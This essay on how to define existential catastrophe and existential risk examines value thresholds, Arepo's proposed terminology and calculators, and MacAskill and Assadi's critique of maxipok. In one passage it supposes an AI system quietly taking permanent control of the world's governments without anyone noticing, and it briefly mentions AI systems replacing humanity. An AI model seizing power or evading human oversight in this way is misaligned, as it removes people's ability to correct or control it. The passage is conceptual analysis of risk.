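Either an event or a long process can cause an existential loss. "Probably" means more likely than not, and ten years is an arbitrary limit that forecasters could change. The outcome has to become likely within that limit, but the harm itself can come centuries later. If a decade of emissions made an eventual collapse almost certain, that would be an existential catastrophe even if the collapse took 500 years.

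In the slow decline case, where the future loses 10% of its remaining value every 20 years, an existential loss has occurred after seven steps, or 140 years. No ten-year period contains more than one step, so there is never an existential catastrophe. To avoid counting hundreds of overlapping losses, people would have to name a starting date and measure losses from it. They could still disagree about the date, but the disagreement would be visible.

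The definition also helps forecasters with mixed cases, such as Kasirzadeh's scenario in which years of slow weakening end in a sudden collapse. Because every existential catastrophe is also an existential loss, a forecaster can estimate the total chance of an existential loss and then say how much of that chance comes from catastrophes, without counting the same lost future twice.

The catastrophe is harder to date when a dictator gains power in stages. Forethought describes a dictator who secures power for only 10 years, uses that time to find a way to stay for 20 more, and then gains artificial general intelligence, which makes the regime permanent. Suppose a free future is worth 100 units, and the chance of a permanent regime rises from 0% to 20%, then 60%, then 100%. Expected value falls from 100 to 80, then 40, then 0. If each fall is quick and the falls are more than ten years apart,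 only the last one removes more than half of the remaining value, so the catastrophe happens when the dictator gets the AI. With a time limit of 30 years, the whole rise to power could count as one catastrophe.

Near misses remain a problem. Switching on a doomsday device with a 60% chance of killing everyone still counts as an existential catastrophe, even if the device fails. Requiring a 90% chance that the loss will last would exclude this case, but it would also exclude a takeover with an 80% chance of being permanent. When the only possible outcomes are a full future and nothing, this requirement has the same effect as raising the threshold α to 90%, because the chance of a permanent loss equals the fraction of expected value lost.

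### Comparing the definitions

The table sets α at 50%. Except where a row notes a change, humanity starts with a 90% chance of a future worth 10<sup>34</sup> units and a 10% chance of nothing. The permanence column applies Greaves's footnote, using the probabilities at the time of the event.

| Case | Expected loss | Expected loss and permanence | One standard deviation | Floor of 10<sup>30</sup> | List of endpoints | Existential loss | Existential catastrophe |
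| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sudden extinction when a good future had only a 10% chance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover with a 1% chance of escape, and people do escape | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brief torture of an astronomical number of people | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No |
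| Sudden takeover, with a dystopia for 95% of the remaining time | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Slow decline in 30 small steps | No | No | No | No | Possibly | Yes | No |
| Lock-in of a happy Earth when a vast future was likely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lock-in of a happy Earth when a vast future had a 0.1% chance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

It is unclear how the floor classifies the torture because Kiely doesn't say whether past suffering counts against the total. The floor misses both the 95% dystopia and the slow decline because a few per cent of 10<sup>34</sup> is still far above 10<sup>30</sup>. The value-based definitions would agree with each other about a harmless act that happens to lead to tyranny, and about a leak revealing that a regime is permanent, as long as they all use imaging to separate causes from evidence.

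The two-part definition does best on takeovers and slow losses, but no better than plain expected value on the happy Earth. It also excludes the torture, and that is the only verdict in its "existential loss" column that depends on requiring that the loss will probably last. Expected value already covers the whole future, so a short episode can destroy most of that value only if it is astronomically bad. Requiring permanence therefore makes much less difference than its place in so many definitions suggests.

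### Which requirements conflict

Requiring that an existential catastrophe probably leave people much worse off than they would have been correctly excludes the loss of a remote chance of a vast future, but it also wrongly excludes extinction in a dangerous world. In both cases, humanity loses something good that it would probably never have had. If the vast future had a 0.1% chance, someone who locks in a happy Earth causes no existential loss under this requirement, because 99.9% of the time nobody would have been better off. But if humanity has only a 10% chance of a good future, extinction probably leaves it no worse off either, so extinction doesn't count. The standard deviation test also gives the right answer for the happy Earth and the wrong one for extinction, for much the same reason.

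The two cases differ in what remains afterwards, which is a billion years of happiness in one and nothing in the other. A definition that gives the intuitive answer to both must therefore depend on how good the remaining future is, as Kiely's floor is meant to ensure.

That conflicts with the requirement to include every outcome about as bad as extinction. Suppose a future worth 10<sup>34</sup> units was nearly certain, and a treaty locks in a happy Earth worth 10<sup>20</sup> instead. If value simply adds up, the loss is only one part in a hundred trillion smaller than the loss from extinction, so no definition can include every loss of that size and also exclude the happy Earth. We can give up one of the two requirements, or reject the assumption that value simply adds up and face the problems that come with an upper limit on value.

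Even the two-part definition doesn't guarantee that people would recognise an existential catastrophe. Suppose an AI system takes permanent control of the world's governments within a year, living standards rise, and nobody realises the takeover can't be reversed. If most of the future's expected value is gone, this is an existential catastrophe under the definition, though hardly anyone alive would call it one. We could add a condition that people must notice serious harm at the time, but the takeover would then be only an existential loss, like a decline that took six centuries, even though it happened within a year.

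## Is a yes-or-no category worth keeping at all?

Every definition so far sorts events into those that are existential catastrophes and those that aren't. If an event is so bad because of the value it destroys, this sorting may be unnecessary. We could state how much expected value each event would destroy, without having to agree on where to draw the line.

Any threshold discards information about the size of a loss. Suppose α, the fraction of expected value that an event must destroy to count as an existential catastrophe, is 50%. A government can prevent only one of two dangers, a 10% chance of losing 49 units out of 100 or a 5% chance of losing 51. Preventing the first saves 4.9 units on average, and preventing the second saves about 2.6. But only the 51-unit loss is an existential catastrophe, so a government that wants to minimise existential risk will prevent the second. By the same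 standard, reducing a loss from 100 units to 52 achieves nothing, while reducing one from 51 to 49 is a complete success.

### Loaded terms

In 2022, the forum writer Arepo argued in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* that the field's vocabulary had turned rough guides into fixed assumptions. For example, "existential catastrophe" covers a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies but never spreads into the universe. If everyone adopted an ethical view that gave no weight to creating vast numbers of extra people, that could also count as an existential catastrophe. Arepo strongly favours creating these people, but thinks the terminology shouldn't settle the question.

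Arepo also objects to dividing disasters into recoverable and unrecoverable ones. If "unrecoverable" means that long-term success has become unlikely, we may already be in an unrecoverable state, since our chances are low today on some assumptions. Writers also use "recovery" to mean anything from regaining industry to regaining a space programme that could settle other planets.

Fixed damage thresholds cause a different problem because the economy grows. The world economy was about 2.5 times as large in 2022 as it was 20 years earlier, so a loss of $10 trillion, a common threshold for a global catastrophe, had become a much smaller share of it. Concentrating on large disasters also assumes that immediate damage is a good guide to long-term damage. Arepo accepts this assumption for extinction but thinks it needs an argument for smaller disasters.

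Arepo would keep categories for things that differ in kind, like plants and animals, and avoid them for things that differ mainly in size, like mountains and hills. The broadest replacement term, "longtermist regress", means any noteworthy fall in the expected value of the long-term future, which can include a pandemic or a financial crisis. A "contraction" lowers the expected number of people, and an "average wellbeing decrease" lowers how well we expect them to live. A contraction that sets civilisation back past a recognisable stage, such as industrial technology, is a "milestone contraction".

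Arepo at first treated population and wellbeing as the two factors that make up expected value, but a commenter showed that this fails when the two are correlated. Suppose the future will certainly have a population of 3 and a wellbeing of 3 per person, in arbitrary units, for a total of 9. An event replaces this with an equal chance of a population of 7 with a wellbeing of 1 per person or a population of 1 with a wellbeing of 7. The total is now 7 either way, so the event has destroyed over a fifth of the value. But the average population and the average wellbeing have both risen from 3 to 4, so the event is neither a contraction nor a wellbeing decrease.

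Arepo accepted the correction and kept both terms as rough guides. So even a vocabulary designed around expected value needed categories that can mislead. "Noteworthy" is also a threshold, though not a numerical one.

### Setbacks as fractions of extinction

In *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* (2024), Arepo proposes asking how an event affects the expected size of future civilisation or, more simply, the probability that our descendants ever become interstellar. This would replace the question of whether the event destroys most of humanity's potential.

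Arepo built two calculators for this purpose. They assume that an interstellar civilisation would achieve some astronomically large value, V, and that any other future is worth practically nothing by comparison. If we have a 52% chance of becoming interstellar, the future is worth 0.52V, and that is what extinction would cost. A smaller disaster costs V multiplied by the amount it lowers this chance. The table shows some results from *Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, based on an early estimate that Arepo warns readers not to take too seriously:

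| State of civilisation | Chance of becoming interstellar | Loss compared with extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As it is now | 52% | 0% |
| Back to industrial technology too weak to threaten civilisation | 27% | 48% |
| Back to preindustrial technology | 23% | 56% |
| Settled on more than one planet | 78% | −50% (a gain) |

With α at 50%, the fall to preindustrial technology is an existential catastrophe and the fall to industrial technology isn't, although they leave almost the same chance of success. The percentages show how similar the two collapses are and let us compare them with extinction. If an event is a tenth as bad as extinction but ten times as likely, preventing it is as valuable as preventing extinction.

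The results depend heavily on the inputs, which Arepo admits are guesses. With more optimistic inputs to the more detailed calculator, the preindustrial collapse is only 17% as bad as extinction, and the industrial one 2%. Someone who uses the categories has to make similar guesses to decide whether a collapse is existential, but readers can't see those guesses in the label.

The calculators still use a yes-or-no division, but for outcomes rather than events, because a civilisation either becomes interstellar and achieves V or achieves almost nothing. A tyranny that spread through the galaxy would count as a complete success. Arepo calls the constant V an oversimplification, but it matters here because the case for an all-or-nothing category depends on whether futures really divide this way.

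### Saving the world and making it worse

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, addresses that question by criticising maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe.

MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. A future with a catastrophe counts as zero. The subscript x stands for the action, and b for a baseline in which we waste the time or money instead. The action then changes expected value by

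(P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>) × K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub> × (K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>).

The part before the plus sign is the action's "existential impact", which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The part after it is the "trajectory impact", which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens.

In their main example, advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0. But it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. If the future is worth 100 units without the world government or extinction, the change in expected value is

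(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4.

Expected value falls from 99 units to 95, but maxipok still favours the world government, because a loss of 5% isn't drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe. The government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%. At 6%, for example, it would raise expected value from 94 to 95.

Maxipok can go wrong if the definition leaves out a terrible outcome, as with the treaty that lowered the risk of extinction but made a permanent tyranny more likely. The world government case is a harder problem, because the definition leaves out only a small loss, as it is meant to. Lowering α to 4% wouldn't help, because a 5% loss would then be in the same category as extinction, and anyone following maxipok would prefer a 9% chance of extinction to a 10% chance of a 5% loss.

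### Do futures form two clusters?

Bostrom anticipated part of this criticism. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they range continuously from good to bad and are about equally plausible.

MacAskill and Assadi turn this condition into an assumption they call Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, the values of possible futures cluster either near zero or around some very high value, with little probability in between, and nothing we do can change this. Maxipok would then be very nearly right. For example, if the bad futures are worth 0 to 1 units and the good ones 99 to 100, improving a future within its cluster gains at most 1 unit, while moving from the bad cluster to the good one gains at least 98.

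One reason to expect two clusters is that good societies might keep improving. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best course over time. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that any society good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible would go on to achieve, say, 90%. They doubt this, because an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid any argument that could change his mind.

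They also consider an economic version of the argument. Very rich people run out of things they want for themselves, so even a weak wish to do good might eventually direct most of their spending. But that wish could be misguided, and they might build endless temples to a favourite god. Some selfish wishes also can't be satisfied by any amount of wealth, such as when many people each want to be the richest person alive.

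Futures would also cluster if value had a low upper limit, since most surviving civilisations would come close to it. This works only if the limit is low enough for most futures to approach, but high enough that we aren't already near it. A limit would also make the value of our choices depend on what ancient societies or distant aliens had achieved, even though their achievements seem irrelevant. Because badness has no similar limit, bad futures could range from slightly bad to extremely bad instead of clustering near zero.

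A third possibility is that the best uses of resources are so much better than the rest, perhaps a thousand times better, that any future without them is worth almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, and the evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that a few experiences far exceed the others. But our sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same.

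Even if the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest, different groups may control different parts of space. Suppose that groups using their resources in the best way hold 30% of the star systems, and the others produce almost nothing of value. The future would then be worth about 30% as much as the best possible one. An agreement that raised their share to 31% would make a lasting improvement without preventing any catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi think such a division could last, because the distances between stars may make each system easy to defend.

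A forum commenter replied that dividing space among a vast number of groups could support Dichotomy. The groups' differences would average out, so most surviving futures would be about equally good, and the priority would be avoiding extinction before the division. But this assumes that the groups go wrong independently. If they all inherited the same bad law on the treatment of digital minds, for example, every group would do worse and the average would fall.

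Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that futures form two tight clusters and a 50% chance that they are spread evenly. Half of your probability is then spread over the whole range, so your overall distribution doesn't form two tight clusters. The clusters could still matter most if the stakes were much higher on the two-cluster view, but MacAskill and Assadi argue that this reasoning gives too much weight to whichever view has the largest stakes.

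Someone could give up Dichotomy and still defend maxipok by claiming that the effects of everything short of an existential catastrophe eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi reply that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They add that if the effects of everything except the end of civilisation did fade, the right rule would be to maximise the chance that a civilisation originating with humans survives. That rule is narrower than maxipok and would give no reason to prevent AI systems from replacing us, because their civilisation would also have originated with humans.

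Together, these arguments make the strict form of Dichotomy hard to believe. But they don't show that futures are spread evenly, and looser clustering might be enough to make the category useful.

### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Assadi propose that people who care about the long term should work on a broader category, "grand challenges". These are events where people's decisions could raise or lower the expected value of the future by 0.1% or more. Their examples include the rights of digital beings, the governance of space, and the institutions in place when very powerful AI arrives. The world government qualifies, since it changes expected value by about 4%.

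This category also has a threshold, and 0.1% is as arbitrary as 50%. But a low threshold does less harm, because we would ignore only changes smaller than 0.1%, while with α at 50% we could ignore a loss of nearly half the future. Many small events could still add up to a large loss, as in the slow decline case.

People also use the grand challenge category for a different purpose, to identify decisions that deserve careful thought. They then have to compare the options by their value. Minimising the number of grand challenges would make no sense, because a grand challenge can be an opportunity as well as a danger. A threshold is much safer as a way to decide what to examine than as a goal.

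### A rule of thumb

In forum replies collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects to calling maxipok "false". Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, and rules of thumb sometimes give wrong answers. Cotton-Barratt thinks we should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules its users might have adopted.

Cotton-Barratt also thinks MacAskill and Assadi argue against too strong a version of maxipok. Under their precise version, in the highest-stakes decisions, any action that is close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. Even when he broadly accepted maxipok, he wasn't sure he would have agreed to that. To abandon the rule, he would want practical guidance for finding better actions, not just proof that some exist. He credits MacAskill and Assadi with suggesting alternatives, but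 says they don't directly argue that pursuing these would work out better on average.

This is a fair defence of the rule, but how often maxipok leads to the best choice depends on the size of the risk. If the chance of existential catastrophe is one in six, which is Ord's estimate for the next hundred years, and a good future is worth 100 units, then the expected value is about 83 units, and removing all the risk would add about 17. Matching that gain without reducing the risk would require making a future without catastrophe 20% better, so maxipok will often lead to the right choice. If the risk is only 1%, making that future slightly more than 1% better does more good than removing the risk.

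Cotton-Barratt also suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy. He thinks that most lock-ins that have predictable effects and move us away from the best outcomes would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. Those lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, so anyone following maxipok would already try to avoid them. He grants exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. The world government would be another, since it keeps 95% of the value. The disagreement is therefore partly empirical, and nobody has good data on how bad typical lock-ins would be.

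Another commenter on the forum defended maxipok as easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do anything that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in. This is a strong argument for a category, but it supports a narrower one than Bostrom's. Governments could agree that extinction is a disaster without agreeing on whether a comfortable future under AI control, or a free society that never leaves the Earth, is one too. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp object to value-based definitions for a similar reason.

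Agreement would be even harder if people talked only about expected value. They would need a number for every outcome, which means deciding how much better a galactic civilisation would be than a happy Earth. A category only requires them to agree on which outcomes are terrible.

A reader of *Against Maxipok*, the short version of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, complained that maxipok assumes we know how to reduce existential risk, when we don't know whether slowing AI development would reduce it. This is a serious practical problem, but it isn't a reason to drop the category. If we can't tell whether a policy makes extinction more or less likely, we can't calculate its effect on expected value either.

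### What an average leaves out

A single expected value also discards information. Suppose one policy makes the future certain to be worth 95 units, while another gives a 95% chance of 100 units and a 5% chance of immediate extinction. Both have an expected value of 95, but many people would strongly prefer the first. They would also prepare differently, with reform for a small permanent loss and emergency precautions for a 5% chance of extinction.

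Anyone who uses only expected value must treat the two policies as equally good. They may be right, but people who are more cautious about risk need to know the chance of the worst outcomes as well as the average. In this example, the probability of extinction gives them that information, and the probability of existential catastrophe does the same for a wider group of outcomes. Greaves's definition can accommodate these people, but they would lose this information if everyone reported only averages.

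### When the threshold matters

How much the choice of α matters depends on how the possible futures are distributed. Suppose a future without any lock-in is worth 100 units, and we want to know the chance that a lock-in would be an existential catastrophe. Here are three views about how much value would be left:

| Value left after a lock-in | Chance of existential catastrophe, α = 50% | Chance of existential catastrophe, α = 90% | Average value left |
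| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two clusters: 20% chance of 0–2 units, 80% chance of 98–100 | 20% | 20% | 79 |
| Mostly drastic: 80% chance of 0–10 units, 20% chance of 10–100 | 89% | 80% | 15 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 100 | 50% | 10% | 50 |

(Within each range, every value is equally likely.)

If futures form two clusters, any threshold in the gap between them gives the same answer, so Greaves can leave α vague without settling whether it should be 50% or 90%. On something like Cotton-Barratt's weaker view, where most lock-ins are drastic, the choice of threshold changes the estimate by only nine percentage points, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in such a forecast.

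If futures are evenly spread, however, the risk is five times as high with α at 50% as with α at 90%, and nothing about the futures gives a reason to choose either number. The category can also make the better of two prospects look worse. With α at 90%, the two-cluster lock-in appears twice as risky as the evenly spread one, although it leaves far more value on average. Switching to the standard-deviation definition would still leave an arbitrary line.

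Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by giving separate probabilities of losing at least 10%, 50% and 90% of the future's value. On the evenly spread view, these would be 90%, 50% and 10%, so readers can see that the answer depends on the threshold. On the two-cluster view, all three would be 20%, so a single figure for existential risk would be just as informative.
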